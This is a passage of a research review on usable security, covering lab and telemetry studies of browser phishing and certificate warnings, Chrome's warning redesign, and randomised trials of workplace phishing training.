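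Many researchers in the field doubt that their work reaches practice. Haney and colleagues surveyed 133 of them in 2023, about 80% of them at academic institutions. Only 34% thought their research often or always had a direct effect on practice, and 16% did not know. Although 86% considered it important to produce material for practitioners, only 38% did so often or always. One doctoral student said they had no time for it because graduating required papers at top conferences, and a faculty member said that publications for practitioners did not count towards promotion.

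The researchers' most common complaint about getting results to practitioners, made by 41% of them, was that practitioners showed little interest. However, Haney, Cunningham and Furman surveyed 152 cybersecurity practitioners and found that they were eager for the research but struggled to apply it. Both surveys probably attracted people who cared about the subject, so these practitioners may have been more eager than most.

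Researchers at SOUPS have started to examine the field's methods. The papers listed in researchr's *SOUPS 2025* (2025) include one on the misuse of statistics in the field and a replication of a ten-year-old study comparing the security habits of experts and non-experts. A workshop at SOUPS (2026) focused on real-world effects. Its organisers wrote that projects too often end with a published paper, and that the field has no established methods for finding out whether anyone adopts its recommendations.

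## Laboratory studies of browser warnings, 2005 to 2011

Few people tried to encrypt email, but everyone who used the web in the 2000s saw their browser's security signals, and researchers soon began testing these in the laboratory. Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You’ve Been Warned*, distinguished passive warnings from active ones. A passive warning changes a colour or adds an icon or text, usually in a toolbar, while the user carries on. An active warning interrupts the user, often with a full page in place of the website, and makes them choose between leaving and continuing. The padlock that marks an HTTPS connection is also a passive sign, but an awkward one because users have to notice when it is missing.

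### What triggers a warning

Browsers compare the address of each page with a list of known phishing sites and warn the user if they find a match. These warnings are rarely wrong. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) considered the rate of false alarms from Google's list low enough to ignore.

Browsers show a certificate warning when a site's certificate fails their check, for example because no trusted authority signed it, it names the wrong address or it has expired. The check is meant to catch man-in-the-middle attacks, in which, for example, someone on the network between a browser and a bank poses as the bank. The attacker normally can't get a trusted authority to sign a certificate in the bank's name, so the certificate the browser receives fails the check.

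However, a failure also occurs when a bank forgets to renew its certificate or a small site signs its own to save money. In *Improving SSL warnings* (SSL is an older name for the encryption behind HTTPS), Felt lists other causes unrelated to the website, including a wrong clock on the user's computer, antivirus software, and school or office networks. The browser usually can't distinguish these failures from an attack, so it warns about them all.

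### Passive signs

In *Gathering Evidence* (2005), Whalen and Inkpen tracked the eye movements of 16 people as they browsed. When browsing normally, none of the participants looked at the padlock or any other sign of HTTPS. But they were using card details invented for the study, and *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) points out that many took no care to protect the data because it was not theirs.

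Wu, Miller and Garfinkel (2006) tested passive indicators under more favorable conditions in *Do Security Toolbars Actually Prevent Phishing Attacks?* Their 30 participants played the personal assistant of "John Smith", handling his email and protecting his passwords. They had toolbars that displayed phishing warnings and a tutorial on how to use them. Still, 20 of the 30 fell for at least one attack, and 34% of the attacks succeeded. Many participants ignored the toolbar when a page looked convincing.

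Wu and colleagues then tested ten people with pop-up warnings that interrupted their task. None entered their details on a fake PayPal page, though four fell for an attack on a shopping wish list. The sample was too small to be conclusive, but the result suggested that interrupting users might help.

Passive signs are also easy to forge. An attacker can draw a picture of a browser window inside a web page, with a padlock and the right address. Browser makers tried a stronger sign, a green address bar with the company's name, for businesses that had passed a background check. Egelman and colleagues cite an experiment in which the green bar did not make people less likely to fall for phishing. Participants who had read a help file became less suspicious of fraudulent sites that set off no warning.

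### Removing the signs from a bank login

In 2005 a US financial regulator issued guidance that required banks to strengthen their logins. Several banks responded by adding site-authentication images. The customer chooses a picture, and the bank shows it above the password box at every login. If the picture is missing, the customer should not enter the password.

Schechter and colleagues tested this and two other signs on 67 customers of one bank, most of them students. They asked 28 people to use their own accounts. The other 39 played a doctor doing some banking on a Sunday afternoon, and 20 of those were also told that the doctor cared about security. Software on the laptop altered the pages to suggest an attack, but the real connection to the bank stayed encrypted. Participants logged in four times. The first login was normal, and each of the next three came with a clue that was harder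 to miss than the last:

1. The signs of HTTPS disappeared. All 63 people whose behaviour the researchers could confirm entered the password.
2. A notice that the bank was upgrading the feature, with "maintenance" misspelled, replaced the customer's picture. Of 60 people, 58 entered the password.
3. A full-page certificate warning, copied from Internet Explorer 7, replaced the password page. Of 57 people, 30 went past it and entered the password.

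The last figure combines groups that behaved very differently. Among the role players, 22 of 35 went past the warning page, compared with 8 of the 22 people using their own accounts. Across all three clues, people risking their own passwords were significantly more careful than the role players. This casts some doubt on any study that relies on role-play, including the PGP and *Johnny 2* experiments. But the site-authentication image did little to protect even the people using their own accounts, since 23 of 25 logged in without it.

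The banks' instructions probably made matters worse. Bank of America told customers that if they recognised their picture, they would "know for sure" that they were on the real site, but an attacker relaying traffic between the customer and the bank can show the right picture. At least one participant said he ignored the certificate warning because he had seen his picture. The regulator had got banks to install this protection quickly, but hardly any of their customers used it to protect themselves.

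Patrick (2007), in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, noted that the draft of the study was getting attention in *Wired*, Slashdot and *Computerworld* more than two months before the conference.

### Active warnings against phishing

Egelman and colleagues told 60 people that they were taking part in a study of online shopping. Each participant bought a box of paper clips from Amazon and something cheap from an eBay shop, using their own credit card and email account. After each purchase, the experimenter sent a phishing email in the seller's name and asked the participant to check that the order had gone through. All but two people clicked a link in one of the fake emails.

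None of the 20 people who used Firefox 2 entered their details on the fake site, where the browser dimmed the page and put a warning on top. Of the 20 people assigned to Internet Explorer 7's full-page active warning, 19 clicked a link and saw it, and 9 entered their details at least once. The browser also had a passive warning, a small box with no advice on what to do, and 9 of the 10 people in that group entered their details. So did 9 of 10 in a control group who saw no warning.

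The passive warning could take five seconds to appear, and if a participant was already typing, the keystrokes dismissed it. Six of the ten participants missed it at least once for this reason. This flaw was specific to that warning's design, which also lacked the choices that the active warnings offered, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of interruption.

Half of the participants shown Internet Explorer's active warning said they had seen it before, compared with a fifth of those shown Firefox's. Many in the Internet Explorer group had probably seen a different warning, because the browser used a similar page for faulty certificates. One participant said, "Oh, I always ignore those." People had learned from harmless certificate warnings to ignore a phishing warning that was almost certainly right.

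A warning could protect people who did not understand it. Two participants took Internet Explorer's warning page to mean that the website was broken. They closed it and clicked the link in the email again, repeating this four or five times before they gave up, and their passwords stayed safe. About a third of those who left the fake sites thought their orders would be cancelled, because they still believed Amazon or eBay had sent the emails.

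The researchers assigned people to groups by the browser they already used, and people who chose Firefox in 2007 may have been more careful to begin with, although the two active-warning groups contained equal numbers of technical novices. Finding no victims among 20 people is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%.

### Certificate warnings

For *Why Phishing Works*, Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006) asked 22 people to tell real websites from fakes, and one of the sites triggered a pop-up about its certificate. Fifteen people accepted the certificate without hesitation, though they knew to look for signs of fraud. Only one participant could later describe the pop-up's message.

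In *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues reported the largest of these experiments. In an online survey of 409 people, fewer than half said they would continue to a site after seeing a certificate warning. In the laboratory, 100 people looked up information on their bank's website and in a university library catalogue, and saw a warning at each. The table shows the share who ignored the warning in each of three browsers.

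| Browser | Bank | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | 90% | 95% |
| Firefox 3 | 55% | 60% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | 90% | 100% |

People treated the warnings for a bank and a library catalogue almost alike, even though an impostor can do much more damage by posing as a bank. The browser made a much bigger difference. Firefox 2 used a pop-up that people could dismiss with one click, while Firefox 3 made them go through several steps to add an exception for the site. Some of those who turned back in Firefox 3 may have understood the risk, and others may have failed to work out how to continue, but the percentages don't distinguish between the two groups.

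### How often the person who ignores a warning is right

Whether these numbers show carelessness depends on how many of the warnings people see are false alarms. In an invented example where one certificate warning in 10,000 marks a real attack, someone who ignores every warning makes the right call 9,999 times out of 10,000. If that person sees one warning a week, they will meet a real attack about once in 192 years. Obeying every warning would avoid that attack but would also mean abandoning 9,999 harmless pages.

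If the browser maker removed 99% of the false alarms, about 100 would remain for each real attack, so ignoring a warning would still be right about 99% of the time. But the same person would see a warning only about once every two years, and would get much less practice in dismissing them. Better wording doesn't change these ratios unless it helps people recognise the real attack.

Even if ignoring warnings is right 99.99% of the time, whether it is a good policy depends on how much harm the one attack does compared with the inconvenience of abandoning all the pages. Cormac Herley of Microsoft made this comparison for security advice in general. The example applies only to certificate warnings, since someone who ignores phishing warnings is nearly always wrong.

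An average can also hide a sudden change. In May 2011 EFF described a man-in-the-middle attack on Facebook users in Syria, reportedly by the country's telecoms ministry. The forged certificate was crude, and browsers warned about it. For a Syrian opening Facebook that week, the warning probably meant a real attack, but it looked the same as the harmless ones. EFF feared that people would click through by reflex and hand over their accounts, and advised Syrians who saw the warning not to log in. It added that many governments have influence over a certificate authority and could carry out the same attack without triggering a warning.

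### What the field believed by 2011

In 2011, a subscriber to an EFF mailing list asked whether anyone had "real usability experiments" on how people respond to certificate warnings. Eckersley (2011), in *Syrian fake certificate for Facebook*, replied with only a link to the *Crying Wolf* paper. By then researchers broadly agreed that passive signs fail and that users dismiss most certificate warnings.

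The evidence against passive signs was strong and consistent across studies that used eye tracking, role-play and participants' own bank accounts. Some studies also made the signs easier to notice than they would be at home, by training participants to use them or telling them to look for fakes. People who overlook a sign in those conditions are unlikely to notice it when they are busy paying a bill.

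The claim about certificate warnings had weaker support because the laboratory setting probably made participants more likely to ignore them. Participants may have felt safe on a university's computer, and they wanted to finish their task. Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the *Crying Wolf* experiment and concluded that such factors had inflated the results. The rates also varied widely, from 36% among people using their own accounts in the 2007 bank study to 100% for the library page in Internet Explorer. The claim that most users ignore certificate warnings is therefore more accurate for particular warnings in particular settings than for users in general.

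Cranor, who co-wrote *Crying Wolf*, drew a broader lesson, telling SC Magazine that warnings "are not an effective way of addressing computer security". Yet in the phishing study she had published a year earlier, the Firefox warning protected all 20 people who saw it. Akhawe and Felt trace security professionals' view of users as "oblivious" to these laboratory studies, most of which tested warnings that browser makers later replaced or heavily revised. In 2013 they published the first large-scale figures on how people responded to warnings on their own computers. The click-through rate for certificate warnings was more than twice as high in Chrome as in Firefox.

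## Browser telemetry and the redesign of warnings, 2011 to 2018

In 2011 Sotirakopoulos and colleagues published a replication of the *Crying Wolf* experiment with a more representative group of participants. According to Akhawe and Felt, 80% of participants using Firefox 3.5 and 72% of those using Internet Explorer 7 went past a certificate warning on their bank's website. But more than 40% of the participants said the laboratory had influenced their decision. The group's short account, *The Lab Study Troubles* (LERSSE, 2011), describes a strong disparity between what people did in the laboratory and what they said they would do at their own computers.

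This is a problem of ecological validity, the degree to which behaviour in a study matches behaviour in ordinary life. The participants' own explanation doesn't settle the matter, because someone who has just ignored a warning in front of a researcher has a good reason to blame the study setting. Researchers needed data on how people responded to warnings at home.

### Counting warnings inside the browser

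Akhawe was an intern at Mozilla and Felt worked at Google, so they could use telemetry from both Firefox and Chrome. It recorded each time a browser displayed a warning (an "impression") and whether the user went on to the page or left. If going on took several clicks, only users who completed all of them counted as clicking through. Between 28 April and 5 July 2013, they recorded 25,405,944 impressions. The table shows the click-through rates. A malware warning marks a page that could infect the visitor's computer.

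| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users turned back most of the time at five of the six warnings Akhawe and Felt studied. Users clicked through the Firefox certificate warning 33.0% of the time, compared with 55% to 80% in laboratory experiments on two earlier versions with the same layout but different wording. Akhawe and Felt attribute some of the drop to the artificial setting of those experiments, and say the new wording may also have helped.

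The figures cover only people who agreed to share usage data when they first ran the browser, about 1% of Firefox users, though some pre-release versions shared data by default. Akhawe and Felt suspected that volunteers might be more likely than others to click through dialogs, in which case the true rates would be lower. That is plausible, but they had no data on people who declined.

The Firefox certificate figure is also much less reliable than the total of 25 million impressions suggests. It rests on 10,976 impressions, fewer than one in 2,000 of the total, all from people testing pre-release versions. Firefox's original counter included warnings inside frames, which are sections of a page that load separately and that a visitor may never notice, and it gave a click-through rate of only 4.3%. The corrected counter included only warnings that filled the whole tab and gave a rate of 33.0%,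 but it had not yet reached ordinary users.

### Why the two browsers are hard to compare

Chrome and Firefox took their malware warnings from the same Google list, but if a well-known news site accidentally loaded an advertisement from a listed address, Firefox silently blocked the advertisement, while Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning. Chrome users therefore saw more warnings about sites they trusted. Chrome's weekly clickthrough rate for malware warnings varied between 11.2% and 24.9%, while Firefox's stayed within a percentage point of its average. *Your Reputation Precedes You*, by Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, found that Chrome users consistently heeded malware warnings about sites they had not visited before. Survey respondents said they trusted reputable sites more than the warning.

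Certificate warnings are even harder to compare because Firefox remembered a user's decision by default and Chrome did not. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who comes across two sites with faulty certificates, leaves the first for good, and visits the second nine times. In Firefox, this user sees one warning for each site and ignores one of the two, a click-through rate of 50%. Chrome shows the second site's warning on every visit, so the same behavior means ignoring nine warnings out of ten, a rate of 90%.

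Chrome also did not let users bypass certificate warnings on some important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. These warnings made up 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings, compared with 1% of Firefox's, and the click-through rates excluded them because users had no choice. Chrome's rate therefore omitted many of the sites where people would probably have been most careful. If nobody would have clicked through on those sites, this difference could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the two browsers' rates.

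Comparisons within one browser avoid these problems. Chrome users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer, the most common error, but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. In Firefox, users who opened the final dialog before continuing to the site chose to untick the box for remembering their decision in 21.3% of cases. Akhawe and Felt took both results as evidence that at least some users pay attention. But 47% of the Chrome users who clicked through did so within 1.5 seconds, and people dismissed the most common error fastest, as one would expect if they were tired of it. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings.

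### Testing Firefox's warning in Chrome

In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014), Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues controlled for differences between the browsers by putting a copy of Firefox's warning into Chrome. For ten days in August 2013, they randomly assigned a small share of Chrome users to one of six experimental warnings or to a control group that saw Chrome's usual warning. The seven groups were shown warnings 130,754 times in total.

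The control group clicked through 67.9% of warnings, while people shown a copy of the Firefox warning clicked through 56.1%. Since Chrome had assigned the groups at random, the warning's appearance must have caused this difference of about 12 points. The real Firefox warning also ended with a pop-up, at which 15% of people turned back. Chrome had no such pop-up, but if the same share had turned back there, the rate would have fallen by about another 8 points. Design therefore accounts for between 12 and 20 points of the 37-point gap, or roughly a third to a half.

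The experiment also tested popular ideas about what makes warnings work. Psychologists have found that people behave more cooperatively near pictures of watching eyes, so one version of Chrome's warning had a drawing of a policeman staring at the user. Its click-through rate was 68.9%, slightly worse than with no picture. A drawing of a staring criminal lowered the rate to 66.5%, a real but tiny effect. Restyling the Firefox copy to look like a Google product made no difference. Requiring an extra click made no difference either, since 98% of the people who took the first step past the Firefox copy also took the second. Felt and colleagues suggested, by elimination, that Firefox's advantage came from its text, layout or choice of default button.

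### Opinionated design

In 2015 Felt and seven co-authors reported on a completely new Chrome warning. They wanted people to understand it, or at least to stay off the page. They measured the second goal by the adherence rate, the share of warnings that users heed (100% minus the click-through rate).

In their view, a user has to know three things to understand a certificate warning. The suspected attacker is on the network between the computer and the website, so the website may be legitimate. The data at risk is the user's data on that site, not files on the computer. A false alarm is less likely on a site that is normally well run, such as a bank's.

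The old text referred to certificates, security credentials and the computer's operating system. The new one was headed "Your connection is not private" and warned that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. Its reading level dropped from grade 11 to between grades 6 and 7 on a standard readability formula. The team tested it with 7,537 one-question surveys, which people answered to get past a paywall on a news site or similar page.

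The survey results were poor. Respondents had to say whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email risked getting malware or having a hacker read the email. With the new text, 49.2% chose the right answer, up from 37.7%, but guessing would have scored 50%. When asked what data was at risk on Bank of America's site, only 18% picked bank statements, the same as with Chrome's old text, and most chose "All of the above". Respondents did think a hacker was more likely to see their bank balance than the movies they had watched. The researchers took this as a sign that people have some ability to judge false alarms, though it may only mean that people expect hackers to care more about money.

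Researchers who study warnings had recommended text that is brief, simple and free of jargon, but also specific and complete. Felt and her co-authors found that they could not follow all of this advice. They chose brevity and simplicity, and they suggest that a longer or more technical text might have taught people more.

They then tried the warning on users of pre-release versions of Chrome in the summer of 2014, with between 4,000 and 4,700 impressions for each version.

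| Text | Design | Adherence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone barely changed adherence, while the new design nearly doubled it. Felt and her co-authors call their approach "opinionated design": visual cues promote the choice the designers recommend. In the old warning, the buttons for leaving and continuing looked equally important. In the new one, the button for leaving is bright blue, and to continue, the user has to click "Advanced" and then a plain grey link. The experiment can't separate the effects of the colours, the layout and the hidden link because they changed together. In earlier studies, extra steps had raised adherence by 2% to 15%, so the hidden link is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

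Google released the grey version to everyone in Chrome 37 in August 2014. Adherence rose from 37% in the last month of the old warning to 62%, and was still 61% around the end of the year. Each figure is based on more than 20 million impressions. A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, but this one closely matches the experimental result, and the effect lasted too long to be due only to novelty.

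One objection to this design is that it steers people without informing them. The researchers partly shared this concern, since they considered comprehension more important than adherence and wanted to convince users without "confusing, frustrating, or tricking them". They could not measure how many people missed the "Advanced" link or switched to another browser. They monitored Chrome's help forum and saw no complaints from people unable to find how to proceed, but this is a weak check because someone who misses the link may not realise there is anything to complain about. Because most certificate warnings are false alarms, most of the additional people who turned back probably gave up on harmless pages.

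One argument for the design is that half of all decisions in Chrome took no more than 2.1 seconds, which leaves little time for any explanation to work. Giving both buttons the same prominence would also influence users, by suggesting that both choices are equally sensible. And the people who gain most from a push towards safety may have a great deal to lose, like the Syrians who opened Facebook during the 2011 attack. How far that justifies inconveniencing everyone else depends mainly on the number of false alarms, which changing a warning's colours does not reduce.

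### Removing false alarms

In a talk about the redesign, Felt listed three ideals for certificate warnings: they should appear only when the user is under attack, users should understand them, and users should follow their advice. The new design had made progress only on getting users to follow the advice.

One easy improvement was to stop repeating warnings that a user had already judged to be false. *A Week to Remember* (Weinberger, 2016) found that eight major browsers followed four different policies on how long to store such a decision. Storing it too briefly leads to repeated warnings about the same harmless site, while storing it forever makes a single mistake permanent. After a field experiment that tested six policies over several months, Chrome chose to store the decision for a week.

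In *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, Acer, Stark and colleagues (2017) investigated what caused the errors behind Chrome's warnings. Users could tick a box on the warning page to send Google a report with the site's name, the certificate and the time on their computer's clock. The researchers collected about 361 million reports over a year. They attributed an error to the website if Google's web crawler had met the same error there in the previous 30 days. Otherwise, they looked for signs of a problem on the user's device or network, such as a clock showing the wrong date.

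"Where the Wild Warnings Are" (2017) assigned a cause to 62.8% of the reports of certificate errors in Chrome. Half of these errors came from websites. The other half came from users' devices and networks, and earlier studies had missed them because they examined only websites. A third of the errors on Windows came from wrong clocks. A certificate is valid only between two dates, so a computer whose clock is a month behind may reject a new one. Governments ran 65 of the 100 sites that caused the most errors, which is worrying because it teaches people to click through warnings on sites where they pay their taxes.

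On Android, 36% of errors arose because websites had left out the intermediate certificates that link their own certificate to a trusted authority. Unlike other operating systems, Android did not fetch the missing certificates automatically. Acer and colleagues made Chrome fetch them itself, without requiring users to read or understand anything, and by August 2017 the share had fallen to 3.0%.

Chrome began showing people with wrong clocks a page that told them to correct the time. The page had no link to continue, so an attacker could not exploit its milder tone. People corrected their clocks 53% of the time after seeing this page, compared with 3.9% after the general certificate warning. Chrome didn't assign the two pages at random, since it showed the special page only when it detected the problem, but the difference is very large. An explanation can work if the browser knows what is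 wrong and the user can fix it, which is what Microsoft's NEAT guidance meant by "actionable".

Acer and colleagues expected their fixes to replace about a quarter of Chrome's certificate warnings. That would spare people many interruptions but barely change the odds that a given warning was real. In the earlier invented example, one warning in 10,000 marks an attack. Removing a quarter of the warnings, all of them false, raises the rate to one in 7,500.

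### Asking people at the moment of the warning

Click counts do not show why someone ignored a warning. A person who clicks through may not have read it, or may know that the office network causes the error every morning. Researchers use experience sampling to learn the reason, asking people a few questions right after the warning, in their own surroundings.

Robert Reeder led a project with Malkin and Egelman that surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users who had just seen a real warning (*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, 2018). People's reasons for heeding or ignoring the warning were diverse and varied with the situation. The researchers found no single dominant failure, such as habituation, in which people stop noticing something they have seen too often. They concluded that further progress would mean clearing up many smaller misunderstandings.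 That suggests another redesign on the scale of 2014 would gain less, although people may partly invent their explanations of a two-second decision afterwards.

The result seems to conflict with laboratory work on habituation. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) used brain scans and eye tracking, and found that people habituated to repeated warnings over five days in the same pattern as in single-session studies. Warnings that kept changing their appearance held attention much better. Both results could be right, because Google's data from 2014 indicated that most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month, which gave them far less opportunity to get used to warnings than people who see them repeatedly in an experiment.

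### Laboratory, survey and telemetry evidence

A laboratory experiment is still the best way to see how people respond to an attack, because the researcher stages the attack and so knows the right answer. The researcher can also watch where people look and ask what they were thinking. A study needs only a few dozen participants, so any university can afford one. The drawback is that participants know somebody has arranged the situation. Results also go out of date quickly. LERSSE reports that rapid changes in web technology made it difficult to repeat a study only two years old.

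Surveys cost little and can test what people understand, but they may not predict what people will do. In the *Crying Wolf* study, people in the laboratory ignored certificate warnings more often than survey respondents had said they would. The later figure of 33.0% for Firefox is closer to the survey result than to the experimental one, but the warnings had changed in between, so the match may be a coincidence. Chrome's new text provides clearer evidence, because it raised correct answers to one survey question by 11.5 percentage points but raised adherence by only 1.2 points.

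Telemetry records what people do when they visit pages for their own reasons, and the samples are large enough to detect small effects. But it doesn't show whether a certificate warning was right. Felt and her co-authors could not tell whether people were more or less careful during real attacks, and Acer and colleagues note that an attacker on the network can block the reports. Telemetry on certificate warnings therefore mostly measures how people respond to false alarms. This matters less for malware and phishing warnings, which are nearly always right.

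Password researchers have been able to check experiments against real behavior more directly. *Measuring Password Guessability for an Entire University* (Mazurek, Komanduri and colleagues, 2013) compared the passwords that more than 25,000 people at Carnegie Mellon used to log in to university systems with passwords from an online study that imitated the university's sign-up process, and with passwords leaked from low-value accounts. The university passwords resembled the study passwords more consistently than they resembled the leaked ones. So an artificial task that closely imitates the real one can produce more representative data than real accounts of a different kind.

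Few outsiders can get data like this, and the password researchers needed their own university's cooperation. Some academics have built smaller substitutes for browser telemetry. The Security Behavior Observatory, described in the slides for *Observing Passwords in Their Natural Habitat*, recorded activity on home Windows computers starting in 2014 and had enrolled about 500 people. CPS-VO's *Berkeley Browser Study* describes a Firefox add-on that surveyed volunteers about browser messages when certain events occurred, without collecting their browsing history.

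A browser company can combine these methods at a scale that researchers without access to a major browser's data cannot match. *Websites Need Your Permission Too*, a later Google study by Harbach, examined the prompts that ask whether a site may send notifications or see the user's location. It used 28 days of telemetry from more than 100 million copies of Chrome and 25,706 answers from users. Most of those who answered gave a rational reason for their decision.

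## Phishing training compared with technical defaults, 2007 to 2026

A browser's phishing warning appears only after someone has followed a link, and only if the fake site is already on the browser's list. Many employers decided to teach their staff to recognise the phishing email itself. The alternative is to change email, office and login software so that a mistaken click does less harm.

### PhishGuru

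Lorrie Cranor's group at Carnegie Mellon developed PhishGuru, which teaches people about phishing while they read their ordinary email. An organisation sends out a harmless imitation of a phishing email. Only people who click the link see the lesson, a short comic strip that explains the mistake and points out the clues in the email. Researchers call this embedded training. It relies on a "teachable moment", since people may pay more attention to advice just after making a mistake.

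The first tests were small. In one from 2007, described in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, three groups of 14 volunteers played a role and worked through a mixture of genuine and fake emails. Blair, Cranor and Kumaraguru's *Results from “Help Us Protect the Carnegie Mellon Community from Identity Theft” study* reports that people trained in the laboratory made better decisions than people who received ordinary security notices. Kumaraguru and Sheng (2008), in *Lessons From a Real World Evaluation of Anti-Phishing Training*, then tried PhishGuru on employees of a Portuguese company. Fewer people fell for the fake emails two days after the lesson, and the improvement lasted a week, but the study had no untrained group for comparison.

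Blair and colleagues sent seven fake phishing emails to 515 volunteers at Carnegie Mellon over 28 days. On the first day, 48.4% of those due to receive training clicked, as did 52.3% of the control group. On the last day, the figures were 24.5% and 44.2%. After allowing for the control group's decline, training reduced clicking by about 16 percentage points. Trained people clicked on genuine emails from the security office about as often as everyone else, so they had not simply learned to avoid links.

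The effect is large, but the participants had all answered an invitation to a study about identity theft, so they were probably more willing than most people to read a lesson on it. Cranor and two colleagues, Jason Hong and Norman Sadeh, co-founded Wombat Security to sell PhishGuru. The company later became part of Proofpoint, a large email security firm.

### A trial with office workers in 2011

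Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues (2014), in *Going Spear Phishing*, repeated parts of this work with 1,359 employees of an organisation in Washington, DC. Its managers thought a comic strip unsuitable for corporate training, so the researchers used a two-column page of text instead. Monthly exercises were also too much for the organisation, so the researchers sent three emails, in February, May and September 2011.

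The first email, a fake notice about timecard changes, fooled 60% of recipients. Clickers in the four training groups saw a lesson that emphasised either gains or losses, for themselves or for their co-workers. Clickers in the control group saw only a short notice that they had fallen for a fake. The second email fooled 34% of the trained clickers and 36% of the untrained ones. The wording of the lesson made no significant difference.

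The control group had only 173 clickers, so the trial could have missed a reduction of up to about ten points, though probably not one as large as Carnegie Mellon's. The emails also differed in difficulty, despite a pilot test to match them.

Many people never read the lesson. By the third email, trained participants who clicked kept the page open for a median of 27 to 38 seconds, depending on the group, while reading all of it took more than a minute. Some thought the page was part of the attack and sensibly closed it at once. One wrote to the help desk that they had followed the link "like an idiot" and then used Task Manager to close the browser.

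### Two large randomised trials

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, tested embedded training and automatic email warnings on the same employees. Their partner company had more than 56,000 staff in logistics, finance, transport and IT. It chose 14,733 of them at random and sent each one eight fake phishing emails between July 2019 and October 2020.

The company randomly assigned half of these people to see a lesson after falling for a fake email. Independently of that, it assigned a third to see a short warning above each fake email, a third a detailed warning, and a third no warning. It counted clicks and also "dangerous actions", such as entering a password or enabling macros (small programs inside a document).

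| Group | Clicks | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 3,087 | 2,155 |
| Lesson | 3,593 | 2,730 |
| No warning | 3,964 | 2,994 |
| Short warning | 1,427 | 998 |
| Detailed warning | 1,289 | 893 |

The group assigned to lessons clicked 16% more often than the group without them, on about 6.1% of the emails they received compared with 5.2%. The absolute difference was small but is unlikely to be due to chance. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the lesson said it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Lain and colleagues suggest that the lesson gave people a false sense of security, but this is only a plausible guess, because just 151 of the 1,000 people asked completed the questionnaire. A specialist firm had designed the lesson according to published guidelines. Reading it was optional, so the trial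 did not test compulsory lessons.

The warnings worked much better. The short warning reduced clicks by 64%, and adding the reasons for suspicion made no significant difference. But the company put warnings only on its own fake emails, so every warning was correct. A real filter would also flag some genuine emails, and people might then ignore its warnings, as they did with certificate warnings. Some participants may also have worked out that a warning meant the email was part of an exercise.

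Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, in eight phishing exercises between January and October 2023. The centre randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Employees in the control group who clicked the link in an exercise email saw an error page that did not mention phishing. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw either a static page or a series of interactive questions, with either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for.

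On average, people in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. After adjusting for the email used and other factors, Ho and colleagues estimated that trained people's odds of clicking were 9.5% lower (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%). The study covers one organisation and counts clicks, not stolen passwords. The error page may also have made some of the control group suspicious, which would make training look slightly less useful than it was.

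The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a new vacation policy. A company that compares click rates before and after training, without a control group, can therefore make the training look effective or ineffective by changing the email.

Differences between test emails are a problem for the training industry's figures. Campus Technology's *Training Cuts Phishing Success* (2018) reports a claim by KnowBe4, a training company, that 27% of staff in education were "phishing-prone" at first and that they were 88% less likely to fall for an email after a year of training. Switching from the vacation email to the password email at UC San Diego Health would produce a 94% drop without any training. The medical centre also used KnowBe4's material for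 its compulsory annual course. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had taken that course and how often they clicked, though they had no group that had never taken it.

### Why the average effects were small

Embedded training reaches few people at a time. In a typical exercise at UC San Diego Health, about 10% of staff clicked the simulated phishing email, so the other 90% saw no lesson. Many of them were still vulnerable, since 56% of all staff clicked at least once over the eight exercises, and hundreds avoided the first seven emails but fell for the eighth.

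More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. If 10% of staff click and 24% of those finish the lesson, each exercise fully trains two or three people in every hundred. People completed repeat lessons about as often as first ones, so fatigue does not seem to explain the low completion rate.

Interactive lessons looked more promising. People who had completed one had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who had received one without completing it. Those who completed the lessons may have been more conscientious employees to begin with. Ho and colleagues reply that completing a static lesson brought no such benefit, and that each additional static lesson completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. This only partly answers the objection, because answering every question takes more effort than scrolling to the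 end of a page, so the interactive lessons may have selected more strongly for conscientious people.

Much of the benefit of training may come from the reminder it provides. Lain, Jost and colleagues found in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) that training could reduce clicking slightly. But according to Ho and colleagues' summary of the results, people who received only an email threatening consequences for future failures did just as well. In the 2011 trial, too, people who learned only that they had been caught did about as well as those who got the full lesson.

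Even a larger effect on each employee might not keep an attacker out. Suppose an attacker sends the same email to 100 people, each with an independent 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9^100, or 99.997%. Lowering each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points reduces this only to 99.98%. A warning that prevented 64% of clicks would still leave a chance of about 97%. If a single click is enough to let the attacker in, the organisation needs some way to limit the damage.

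### Reporting and the case for training

Asking staff to report suspicious emails can help even if few of them do, because one early report can be enough to alert the organisation. Lain and colleagues tested this with a button in the company's email program. Even the least active group of staff, mostly shop workers, reported 7.6% of the fake emails, and office workers reported 22%. About a tenth of all reports arrived within five minutes and at least 30% within half an hour.

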